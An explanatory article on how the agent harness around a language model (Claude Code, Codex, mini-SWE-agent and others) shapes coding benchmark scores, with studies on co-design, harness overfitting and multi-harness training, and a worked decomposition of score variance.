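# Comparing AI models that were built for different agent harnesses

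## What a harness is and what an agent score measures

An AI agent is a language model running inside a harness, the software that builds the model's prompt, runs its tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or run a test, so the harness opens the file or runs the test and returns the result as text. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an agent as a pair of a model and a harness. Many papers call the harness a scaffold.

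The best-known harnesses are for programming. Anthropic makes Claude Code for its Claude models, and OpenAI makes Codex for its GPT models. Each is the native harness for its vendor's models. A neutral harness is one made by someone other than the vendors being compared. The usual example is mini-SWE-agent, a small program from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench. SWE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) built from real problem reports in public software projects.

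An agent's score on such a benchmark is normally its pass rate, the share of tasks on which its work passes the benchmark's tests. Differences between pass rates are given in percentage points, or points for short. Leaderboards tend to list the score next to a model's name, but every score comes from a model running in some harness. Models and harnesses are also getting harder to separate because vendors now practise co-design, training a model and building its harness together so that each fits the other.

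### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page of developer documentation, follows Claude Code through a small job. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model asks to run the tests, and three fail. It reads auth.ts, a code file, and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass. This takes four turns, where a turn (or step) is one call to the model plus any tools the model asks for in that call. The harness's developers had decided a great deal in advance, although this short account makes the model appear to do everything.

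Before a user's request reaches the model, the harness puts other text in front of it: standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and a description of every tool the model may call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex adds to that, including a note on which folders the agent may write to, any instructions the user keeps on file, and the current working directory. The length of this text varies widely between harnesses: *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) puts it at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source harness OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

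The model then replies with a tool call, in this case a request to run the command that starts the tests. The harness finds the request in the reply, checks whether the user's settings allow it, and if so carries it out. The harness also determines which requests are possible. Claude Code offers separate tools for reading, editing and searching files. mini-SWE-agent offers only bash, the Unix command line, so the model would have to print auth.ts with one shell command and rewrite part of it with another. Each command starts in a fresh shell, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next.

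The harness also sets how much tool output the model receives. A large test suite can print thousands of lines. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs mini-SWE-agent, the model receives only the first 5,000 and last 5,000 characters of any output over 10,000 characters, with a notice replacing the middle. If the message explaining one of the three failures is in the missing part, the model has to infer that and request it.

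A harness also needs a rule for handling errors, such as a request in the wrong format or tests that hang. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), which describes an early version, explains that the harness adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop. A stricter harness could end the attempt there. Some of these choices are easy to miss. In *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, the harness runs only the first block of code in the model's reply, so a model that tends to write two blocks per reply would regularly lose the second.

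The auth.ts job is too small to need compaction, but compaction matters on long jobs. At every step, the harness adds the latest output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Compaction means shortening or summarizing the conversation so that the agent can continue past that maximum. Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and unreadable outside OpenAI. mini-SWE-agent does no compaction, so a run ends when it exceeds the window. Harnesses share no standard method, and *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) found seven different strategies in the source code of 13 open-source harnesses.

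A harness also needs a rule for when to end the loop. Claude Code and Codex stop when the model replies without asking for a tool, so a model that pauses to announce its plan ends the run, whether or not the tests pass. mini-SWE-agent continues until the model issues an explicit command to submit. *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by OpenAI's Dominik Kundel, describes a goal mode in Codex, in which the harness keeps sending the model a prompt that restates the goal until the model reports that it has reached it. A model that tends to stop early could therefore look careless under one of these rules and persistent under another.

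### Limits, and what counts as a failure

Benchmarks run unattended, so evaluators cap each run. A step limit caps the number of turns, and a token budget caps the text that passes in and out of the model over a whole task. A timeout caps the time for one command or for the entire attempt, and an output cap limits the length of a single model response. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses typical limits of 200 steps, 2,000,000 combined input and output tokens, and two hours.

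Giving every agent the same limits is often unfair. A harness resends its preamble at each step, so Claude Code's preamble of 16,600 tokens would by itself use up the 2,000,000-token budget in about 120 steps. mini-SWE-agent's preamble would take up 160,000 tokens over all 200 steps. Steps aren't a consistent unit either. In Anthropic's example, one turn contains both the edit to auth.ts and the second run of the tests. Some harnesses also let the model start subagents, which are further copies of itself that work on part of the task, and in Liu and Han's experiments the step limit did not count the subagents' calls. Sometimes the limits themselves differ. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited mini-SWE-agent to 120 commands and five dollars but gave OpenCode only a time limit.

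How a harness handles a limit matters as much as where the limit is set. ProgramBench's harness warns the model when fewer than 20 steps or ten minutes remain, so that the model can leave its work in a usable state. When a response hits the output cap, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode leaves the response cut off. When a run ends at a limit, most evaluators score whatever the agent has left behind. Unfinished work mostly fails, so these runs make up a large share of failures. Of 3,068 failed mini-SWE-agent runs in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), 820 had reached the step limit, and the pass rate doesn't show how many of those would have succeeded with more steps.

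Chance also affects the score. Models choose their words partly at random, so rerunning the same model in the same harness on the same tasks rarely gives an identical result. The flip rate is the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. If six tasks in a hundred go from pass to fail and another six go from fail to pass, the flip rate is 12% but the pass rate is unchanged.

### One tool or a whole product

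mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal. SWE-agent, an earlier harness from the same developers, had special tools for navigating code, but according to the *mini-swe-agent* project page, more capable models no longer need most of this. The core of the new program is about 100 lines long. Its history is "completely linear", meaning that each step adds to the conversation without removing or rearranging earlier text. A researcher can read the whole program in an afternoon and know exactly what text the model received.

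Claude Code and Codex are products for people at work, and much of their design concerns the user. They have rules about which actions need approval, sandboxes that wall off the rest of the computer, web search, subagents, and connections to outside services. In Codex, a second, read-only agent reviews risky actions before they run. Evaluators often have to switch some of these features off. For instance, a benchmark has no user to grant permission, so *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* approved every OpenCode tool call automatically. A score for a product "as shipped" is therefore usually for a slightly different setup from the one a customer installs.

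A small, bash-only harness is the same for every model, but it may affect some models' scores more than others. Kundel reports that OpenAI has trained its models since GPT-5 to edit files through a particular tool, apply_patch. Removing that tool may hurt such a model without affecting one that learned to edit files through the shell. *ProgramBench* therefore claims too much when it says that differences in score come directly from the models because its harness has no hand-made tools or prompts to favour any of them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises the general objection that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others. Even a harness made by a neutral party can favour some models, so its effect on each model has to be measured.

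### Three questions and four designs

People use agent scores to answer at least three different questions, and much of the disagreement over harnesses comes from not saying which one they mean. A researcher who has changed how a model learns wants to know which model is better under equal conditions. A buyer wants to know which product is better as sold, regardless of whether the model or the harness makes it better. Somebody worried about dangerous abilities wants to know the most a model can do, since a person with bad intentions will not keep to the evaluator's default settings.

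The common-harness design addresses the question about equal conditions by running every model in one harness that the evaluator has fixed. SWE-bench has a leaderboard that uses mini-SWE-agent for all models to allow an "apples-to-apples comparison". Its maintainers say they do not tune the setup for higher scores. This design ranks models in that harness. Treating the result as a general ranking requires assuming that another harness would put the models in the same order.

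The native-harness design runs each model in its own vendor's harness. It suits buyers because it compares the products on sale, but it doesn't isolate the model's effect. If Claude in Claude Code beats GPT in Codex by six points, the gap could come from the model, the harness, the fit between them, or some mixture, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

Measuring the most a model can do calls for the best-harness design, in which each model gets the harness it does best in, after equal effort to find one. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through the choice of harness, prompts and budget. Equal effort is hard to ensure because nobody has a good unit for it, and a team will find a good harness faster for a model it knows well. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that customizing the harness for each model also risks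 tuning to the test, which raises the score without raising the model's ability. The result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because no search can rule out a better harness.

A grid design runs several models in each of several harnesses and reports the score for every combination. It contains versions of the other three designs. If two models each run in both native harnesses and a neutral one, the scores from any single harness give a common-harness comparison, and the scores of each model in its own vendor's harness give a native one. Each model's highest score is a rough start on a best-harness comparison. A grid needs many more runs, since ten models in five harnesses make fifty combinations, before any reruns, while a common harness needs ten. The extra runs make it possible to check the common-harness design's assumption that the order of the models does not depend on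 the harness.

### When a harness changes the order

An example with invented numbers shows when that assumption fails. Models A and B each run in two harnesses, with no random variation in their scores.

| Invented case | Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness 2 helps both models | A | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| | B | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| Harness 2 helps only B | A | 50% | 50% | 0 |
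| | B | 45% | 55% | +10 |

Where Harness 2 adds ten points to both models, A leads by five whichever harness the evaluator picks. The harness has a large effect on the scores and none on the ranking, so any common harness gives the right answer. A native-harness comparison can still mislead. Suppose A's vendor makes Harness 1 and B's vendor makes Harness 2. The published scores are then 50% for A and 55% for B, and B looks like the better model although A beats it in both harnesses. (B's product really is better. A buyer who reads the table that way makes no mistake.)

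When Harness 2 helps only B, testing both models in a common harness is also unreliable. A leads by five points in Harness 1 and trails by five in Harness 2, so two careful evaluators who treated both models identically, but used different harnesses, would publish opposite rankings. Averaged over the two harnesses, the models tie at 50%.

This problem is called interaction, the part of a score that comes from a particular pairing of model and harness, beyond what each contributes on average. The mean of the four scores is 50%. B also averages 50%, so it adds nothing to the mean, while Harness 2 averages 52.5%, so it adds 2.5 points. The predicted score for B in Harness 2 is therefore 52.5%, but the actual score is 55%, so the interaction is 2.5 points. The other three scores differ from their predicted values by the same amount, up or down. In the case where both models gain ten points, every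 prediction is exact and the interaction is zero.

This is why the interaction between harness and model, more than the size of the harness effect, makes a comparison unfair. When models share a harness, any effect that is the same for all of them cancels out, but an effect specific to one model stays in its score and is attributed to the model. *How good is your harness?* finds this interaction in real results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

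An interaction does not always reverse a ranking. A's lead after a change of harness is its old lead minus the difference between B's gain and A's gain. In the case where only B gains, A's lead becomes 5 − (10 − 0) = −5, and A falls behind. If A had started 20 points ahead, it would still lead by 10. The closer two models are, the smaller the interaction needed to reverse their order, and leading models are close. In one common-harness ranking that Zhang and colleagues cite, the top six span 4.9 points, so a change of harness that raised the sixth model's score by five points more than the first's would put the sixth ahead of the first.

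## How models come to depend on a harness: Codex and retrained open models

Interactions between models and harnesses can arise in training, and vendors' documents describe how. OpenAI's *Model guidance* includes a guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI optimized for coding "in Codex or similar environments". The guide is for developers who run the model in their own harnesses, and much of its advice would make those harnesses more like Codex. It is evidence of how OpenAI fitted an earlier model to its harness, but OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models and the details may have changed.

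### What GPT-5.3-Codex may lose outside Codex

OpenAI strongly recommends its own exact version of apply_patch, the tool Codex uses to edit files, because it trained the model on that tool's diff format. A diff describes a change to a file by listing the lines to remove and add. OpenAI's format locates the change by the surrounding text instead of the line numbers used in the usual Unix format, and it has its own markers for the start and end of a patch.

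In a harness without apply_patch, the model can still edit files with ordinary shell commands, but it doesn't benefit from its training on the patch format. It may also write a patch in that format anyway, which wastes a step because the harness returns an error. The guide gives no figures for the loss, but parts of it suggest that the loss could be modest. OpenAI's recommended prompt allows other ways of editing where apply_patch works badly, and OpenAI says it trained the model mainly with a terminal tool, so a bash-only harness such as mini-SWE-agent is at least partly familiar to it.

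Some of the guide's advice concerns settings that few evaluators would think to report. OpenAI recommends limiting tool output to 10,000 tokens, half from the beginning and half from the end, to match what the model saw in training. At OpenAI's estimate of four bytes per token, that is about 40,000 characters of English text. mini-SWE-agent, as *ProgramBench* configures it, limits output to 10,000 characters, about a quarter as much. Codex's shell tool has a setting for the folder in which a command runs, and its description includes an instruction to avoid cd, the usual command for changing folders. mini-SWE-agent starts a new shell for every command, so the model has to use cd repeatedly.

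Compaction matters more on long tasks. OpenAI describes its own encrypted version as integrated with the model, and calls the older method, in which the harness has the conversation summarized, a "weaker version" of this. GPT-5.3-Codex may get only the weaker version in another harness, and it gets no compaction in mini-SWE-agent. Other vendors' models can't use OpenAI's encrypted summary, so an evaluator who wants to treat all models identically must withhold it from GPT models too. If the evaluator lets each model use its own vendor's compaction, the models no longer strictly share a harness.

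The guide also tells developers to remove any instructions to announce a plan or give status updates, because these can make the model "stop abruptly" before it has finished. If a harness requires a plan first and ends the run at any reply without a tool call, the model may fail the task without changing any files.

A later part of the guide limits this warning. From GPT-5.3-Codex on, developers can ask for updates if the harness handles a field called "phase", which labels each of the model's messages as commentary or as the final answer. The harness has to store the label and send it back with the message at every later step. OpenAI warns of "significant performance degradation" if the label goes missing. A neutral harness that stores every vendor's messages in one simple format could easily drop the label, and the model would then have a lower pass rate because of the harness's record-keeping.

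### Reinforcement learning in the shipped harness

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process of co-design, whereas OpenAI's guide describes the result. Poolside, which makes coding models, ran the last stage of Laguna's training, reinforcement learning, inside the harness it ships to customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices in its more successful attempts more likely. Laguna received a reward of 1 when its work passed the tests, a penalty of 0.1 if the attempt contained a malformed tool call, and smaller penalties for individual steps in which a tool returned an error. What counts as malformed depends on the harness, so training taught the model the conventions of Poolside's harness along with how to program.

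Poolside also found that a trained model could perform significantly worse in production if the conversation format differed from the one used in training by even a missing newline or a trailing space. Two different harnesses differ by far more than that. To prevent such mismatches, Poolside's engineers added a check, each time the model generates a reply during reinforcement learning, that the training and production formats match exactly.

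Poolside did expose Laguna to other harnesses before the reinforcement learning. It added 1.3 billion tokens of recorded runs from OpenHands (a widely used open-source harness), OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent to a fine-tuning stage, about 3% of the stage's roughly 40 billion tokens per pass. Poolside says this variety improved generalization in its internal evaluations, but gives no figures.

For its published results, Poolside ran Laguna in its own harness and took rivals' scores mostly from their makers' announcements, so these are close to native-harness comparisons. Poolside reasonably explains that agent scores vary so much with the setup that rerunning a rival's model could put the rival at a disadvantage. But some of Laguna's leads are less than a point, and differences that small could easily come from the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, the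 larger Laguna model scored 74.6% against 73.8% for GLM-4.7, and the smaller one scored 69.9% against 69.2% for a Qwen3.5 model of similar size.

### Four fine-tuned models in four harnesses

Outsiders can compare an open model before and after it was trained in a harness, which they can't do with a vendor's closed model. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four open models that other teams had fine-tuned for agent work, along with the two base models those teams had started from. The four models have 30 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in this field often on recordings of successful runs. DCAS itself is a program that translates messages between a harness and a model, so that any model can run inside an unmodified harness such as Claude Code.

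Each model ran on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, with at most 100 turns per task. Two of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on OpenHands recordings. SERA and Nex-N1 came from other training pipelines, and Nex-N1's data mixed several formats. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Highest minus lowest | Share of highest score lost |
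|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 21.0 | 72% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 44.2 | 84% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% | 27.8 | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% | 35.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 13.6 | 49% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% | 29.3 | 59% |

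The drops in score are large. Nebius falls from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego falls to 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode cannot parse the model's tool calls and so found no action to carry out in most runs. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code, because its fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens left almost no room for input in the 32,768-token context they were trained for. Thangarajah and colleagues got them working by extending their context windows, and the table shows the scores after that fix.

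No two harnesses rank the four fine-tuned models in the same order. SERA leads in OpenHands, Nex-N1 in Claude Code and SWE-Lego in mini-SWE-agent, while SERA and Nebius tie for the lead in OpenCode. Each model also comes last in at least one harness.

The OpenHands column is a weakness because the team measured only one of its six scores, for Qwen3-32B, and took the other five from figures others had published. Model makers usually publish scores from settings that suit their models, so drops measured from OpenHands may be somewhat too large. This problem doesn't affect the 25.6 points that Nebius loses between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, because the team ran both itself.

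### Whether fine-tuning causes the dependence

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates the divergence, because each base model's scores vary less across harnesses than those of any fine-tuned model. That comparison holds when the spread is measured in points. The base models' spreads are 21.0 and 13.6, and the smallest among the fine-tuned models is SERA's 27.8.

However, low scores leave little room for a wide spread. Qwen3-30B-A3B never scored above 27.6%, so its spread could not have reached 27.8 points even if it had scored zero in another harness. Qwen3-32B peaked at 29.0% and would have had to fall to 1.2%. The pattern largely disappears when the spread is measured as a share of each model's highest score. Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, which is more than SERA, Nex-N1 or Nebius loses between its best and worst harness. Only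 SWE-Lego, with its unreadable tool calls, loses a larger share. The two base models also differ from each other, since Qwen3-30B-A3B loses the smallest share of all six models.

Models can depend on a harness before anyone fine-tunes them for agent work. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested two pretrained models of about 8 billion parameters. In a minimal harness, Seed-Coder-8B solved 5.0% of SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-8B solved 4.1%, a difference within the margin of error. In SWE-agent, Seed-Coder fell to 0.6% while Qwen stayed at 4.0%. In OpenHands, all 1,000 of Seed-Coder's attempts ended in a harness error without changing any code.

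Fine-tuned models scored higher than their base models in the same harness in 15 of 16 cases, the exception being SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The average gain was about 24 points in OpenHands, 20 in Claude Code, 16 in mini-SWE-agent and 6 in OpenCode. Fine-tuning therefore usually helped even in unfamiliar harnesses, though by very unequal amounts. The gain was not always largest in the training harness. SWE-Lego was trained on OpenHands recordings but gained 30 points in mini-SWE-agent and 24 in OpenHands.

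Another experiment in the same study, in which the team did the training itself, gives better evidence that training can create an interaction. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model, on 576 successful runs that another model, GLM-4.7, had made in Claude Code. Each run contained a plan followed by the work. Here are the scores when the model had no separate planning step at test time.

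| Harness | Before training | After training in Claude Code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 52.8% | +10.0 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | +1.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | +3.8 |

Before the training, the model did best in OpenCode, and afterwards it did best in Claude Code by more than five points. Thangarajah and colleagues stress that the model improved in harnesses it had never seen. That's fair, though a gain of 1.6 points is only eight tasks out of 500 and could be chance. Most of the benefit stayed in the training harness. If a vendor trained a model this way, an evaluator who tested it in OpenCode would miss most of the improvement.

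The team attributes the falls in score to planning habits that models learn from a harness, such as how finely to divide the work and when to stop exploring and start editing. To test this, they gave the untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. This shows that a good plan helps, but it's weak evidence about harness habits. The planning model could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing, so its plan may have contained much of the solution. The 15-point gain is also smaller than several of the falls that planning habits are meant to explain, including Nebius's 29 points. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that planning varies between harnesses along with tool formats, parsers and context limits, and that they have not isolated its effect.

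### Three forms of harness overfitting

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown of what goes wrong. KwaiKAT, the team behind the coding models of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, argues that a model trained in a single fixed harness partly learns to solve tasks under that harness's conventions. This is overfitting, or learning details of the training setup that don't hold elsewhere, and KwaiKAT distinguishes three forms of it.

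Format overfitting means that a model has learned to write actions in one format. When a harness requires a different format, it can parse fewer of the model's requests. SWE-Lego in OpenCode is an extreme example, and a model that kept writing OpenAI-style patches in a harness without apply_patch would be another.

Context-structure overfitting means that a model depends on how its training harness arranges the conversation. If another harness orders the history differently, shortens it differently or leaves out a label, the model's behaviour gets worse even though it can read every word. OpenAI's warning about the phase field describes this kind of sensitivity.

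Control-flow overfitting occurs when a model comes to depend on its training harness to control what happens next. Some harnesses prompt the model to reflect at set points and determine when the task is done. A model trained in such a harness may fail to plan or stop sensibly in one that leaves those decisions to the model.

Some forms of dependence on a harness are easier for an evaluator to notice than others. Unreadable tool calls leave error messages in the record, and a short translation layer can often repair the calls. But when a model plans poorly because a familiar prompt is missing, its record looks just like a weak model's. So an evaluator who fixes the formatting errors can't assume that the remaining gap between two models is a gap in ability.

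### Training in many harnesses

KwaiKAT tries to reduce this dependence by varying the harness during training. Its reinforcement learning ran in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and others, which differ in their tool formats, how they shorten the history and how much guidance they provide. In a separate step, the team randomly rewrote tool names, argument conventions and output formats so that a model could not succeed by memorizing them. The approach is plausible, and similar randomization is common in training robots. But KwaiKAT reports no comparison with a model trained the same way in a single harness. It also ran its main evaluation in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so a score such as 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro (a harder relative of SWE-bench) cannot show whether the model does well in harnesses it wasn't trained in.

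Le and colleagues tested their models in a minimal harness that they had left out of training. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful runs from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent, then applied reinforcement learning using recorded attempts from the same four harnesses. In one version, they judged each attempt against other attempts at the same task in the same harness. In the other, they judged it against attempts at the task in all four. In the training harnesses, reinforcement learning added an average of 0.48 points for the first version and 0.77 for the second. Even the larger gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the minimal harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

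The choice of harness affected the solve rate far more than training did. Averaged over all versions of the model, the solve rate was 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands. This 7.13-point gap is about nine times the larger training gain. The model's mix of searching, editing and testing also changed at least 59 times as much between harnesses as it did with reinforcement learning, on a standard measure of difference.

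This result is discouraging for multi-harness training, but limited. The baseline model had already been trained on all four harnesses, so the experiment measures only what reinforcement learning adds to that training. Le and colleagues did not train a version in just one harness, so they cannot say how much using several harnesses contributed. A model that solves between 2% and 10% of tasks also gives reinforcement learning few successes to learn from.

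Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison in *Harness-S*. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models with ordinary reinforcement learning in DeepSeek Harness alone, and others in a mixture of DeepSeek Harness and Claude Code. They also tried a more selective method, in which the model first makes several attempts at a task in the base harness. Only if all of them fail does the model try again in modified versions of that harness, each built to repair a particular kind of failure. The system picks the versions that seem most suitable from a collection. Training then uses the new attempts in place of the failed ones.

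The scores below are for the 9-billion-parameter model in the unmodified DeepSeek Harness, averaged over three attempts per task. AppWorld covers tasks in simulated phone and web applications, SWE-Gym covers software repairs, and DBBench covers database work.

| Training method | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness only | 53.3% | 25.6% | 67.0% |
| Mixed with Claude Code | 50.9% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
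| Selective use of modified harnesses | 62.3% | 32.5% | 73.4% |

Simply mixing in a second harness lowered scores by 2.4 points on AppWorld and 1.1 on DBBench, but raised them by 1.3 on SWE-Gym. The selective method raised scores by six to nine points on all three. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model follow the same pattern.

The difference probably arose because the modified harnesses made some hard tasks solvable and the model learned from solving them, and it probably has little to do with independence from the harness. This kind of reinforcement learning compares better and worse attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. In the smaller model's AppWorld training, 65% of the groups of attempts contained both successes and failures under the ordinary method, compared with 79% under the selective one.

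All the modified harnesses descend from one base, so training in them gives a model much less variety than training in both Claude Code and Codex. Even so, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that the skills carried over to some extent. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent harness, the selectively trained smaller model did better than the one trained on the mixture, even though the mixture had included Claude Code. The selectively trained model still scored lower in both than in DeepSeek Harness, the harness it came from.

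### Co-design by AI systems

Some developers may find it simpler to improve the model and the harness together and accept the dependence. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do that work. Five models acted as researchers, and each started with a small base model, a bare harness, 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 of access to a stronger "teacher" model. Each researcher could retrain the small model, rewrite the harness or do both, and then submitted the pair for testing in five areas of agent work.

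With a Qwen3.5 model of 9 billion parameters, the starting pair had a weighted average score of 1.1%. GPT-6 Astra raised this to 31.2% and Claude Opus 5 to 24.2%, while the other three researchers reached between 7.9% and 12.2%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 37.4% in a reference harness, so GPT-6 Astra closed 83% of the gap in a day. It did best on structured tasks such as telecom customer service, where the score rose from 0.6% to 73.9%. On a set of command-line tasks it reached 24.4%, compared with 46.5% for the reference pair. The first version that a researcher tested typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain.

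*CoEvoBench* shows that designing a model and harness together is now quick and cheap enough to automate, at least for small models. A developer could fit a model to a new harness in a day, which would make the pair's score even less informative about how the model would do in other harnesses. The paper doesn't test whether training in many harnesses makes a model less dependent on any one of them, because each model had to work only in the harness submitted with it.

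The benchmark's results also don't separate the models from their harnesses. GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, while the other four researchers (Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-max) worked in Claude Code, which is native only to Claude Opus 5. Xiao and colleagues attribute the spread in results to differences in research ability, since every researcher had the same starting point and budget. But three of the five worked in another vendor's harness, and GPT-6 Astra's seven-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is a difference between two model-harness pairings.

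### From small open models to frontier models

These effects are probably smaller in the strongest models. Many of the worst failures were formatting errors, as with SWE-Lego and Seed-Coder, and a more capable model is more likely to follow the instructions for a new tool. Large developers can also make their training more varied. Le and colleagues report that Moonshot varied the harness configuration when it trained Kimi K3. There is also some direct evidence. Thangarajah and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent scores more than 74% with a strong frontier model, and in a recent experiment Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same in three harnesses.

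The mechanism also applies to large models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on a particular patch format and warned developers about a missing label, and Poolside used its shipped harness for models of both 33 billion and 226 billion parameters. Even small effects can matter at the frontier. A 29-point collapse is too large to be mistaken for a real difference between two leading models, but a loss of two or three points from an unfamiliar editing tool would look like a real difference.

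The experiments on open models are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. They give evaluators reason to check any model for unreadable tool calls, missing labels and runs that end after the model writes a plan. Measuring the loss for a frontier model requires running it in both its native harness and a neutral one.

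## A nine-cell experiment: does the harness matter more than the model?

A grid design can measure how much of a score comes from the model, from the harness and from the fit between them. Zhang and colleagues ran a small grid to support what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis, the claim that on long tasks, scores among frontier models of comparable ability often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. If that is right, leaderboards that list only models make gains from harnesses look like gains from models.

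The theoretical argument comes from control engineering. Because a model works only from the text its harness provides, the harness affects whether a run keeps making progress (stability), how fast relevant information drops out of the context (context drift) and how long a correction takes to reach the model (control lag). The harness also determines whether an error message arrives, but the model chooses the next step, and a better model can choose a better one. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the response to errors "does not improve when the model is upgraded". Their argument makes a large harness effect plausible but doesn't show that it exceeds the model's effect. The team did not measure stability, context drift or control lag in its experiment, so the case that the harness matters more rests on the scores.

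### Nine scores

The team ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses, with at most 50 steps per task. According to the benchmark's labels, a person could fix 91 of the 100 within an hour, so these tasks are long only in the number of steps an agent needs.

The minimal harness sends the model the whole conversation, describes every tool at length and passes on raw error messages without retrying. The improved harness summarizes older steps, retrieves the five most relevant ones by keyword search, offers fewer tools and retries temporary failures. The full harness also has the model check its own work at each step, looks for repeated actions and can return the agent to an earlier saved state.

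The scores below are averages of the two runs. The row and column averages are calculated from them.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness adds 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the others. Within any one harness, the best and worst models are at most 5.0 points apart. In the run logs, models using the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught many failed edits and newly broken tests before the model submitted its work, which may help explain the higher scores.

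Each harness also has a different winner: GPT-5.4 in the minimal one, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compared each of the three pairs of models across each of the three pairs of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons, the most possible. If two models swap places between the minimal and improved harnesses, their order in the full harness must match one of those two, so each pair of models can reverse in at most two of its three comparisons. Some of the leads are only half a point, or one attempt in 200, and it would take more reruns to tell whether such reversals exceed chance.

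### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its unit here is squared points. In a complete grid it splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = variance of the model averages + variance of the harness averages + interaction

The harness averages are 4.94 points below, 0.11 below and 5.06 above the overall average of 58.11%, so their variance is (4.94² + 0.11² + 5.06²) / 3 = 16.7. The model averages are much closer together, at 0.06 above, 0.89 above and 0.94 below, so their variance is (0.06² + 0.89² + 0.94²) / 3 = 0.6.

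The rest is interaction. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the predicted score is 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06 = 63.2%. The actual score is 65.5%, which is 2.3 points higher than predicted. The nine squared differences average 1.8. Of the total variance of 19.0 squared points, the harness accounts for 88%, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues calculated their headline ratio of 7.80 differently. They took the variance of each model's scores across the three harnesses (29.56, 12.17 and 13.72), which averages 18.48, and divided that average by 2.37, the average variance of each harness's scores across the three models (1.72, 1.17 and 4.22). The ratios for the two runs separately are 8.72 and 6.76.

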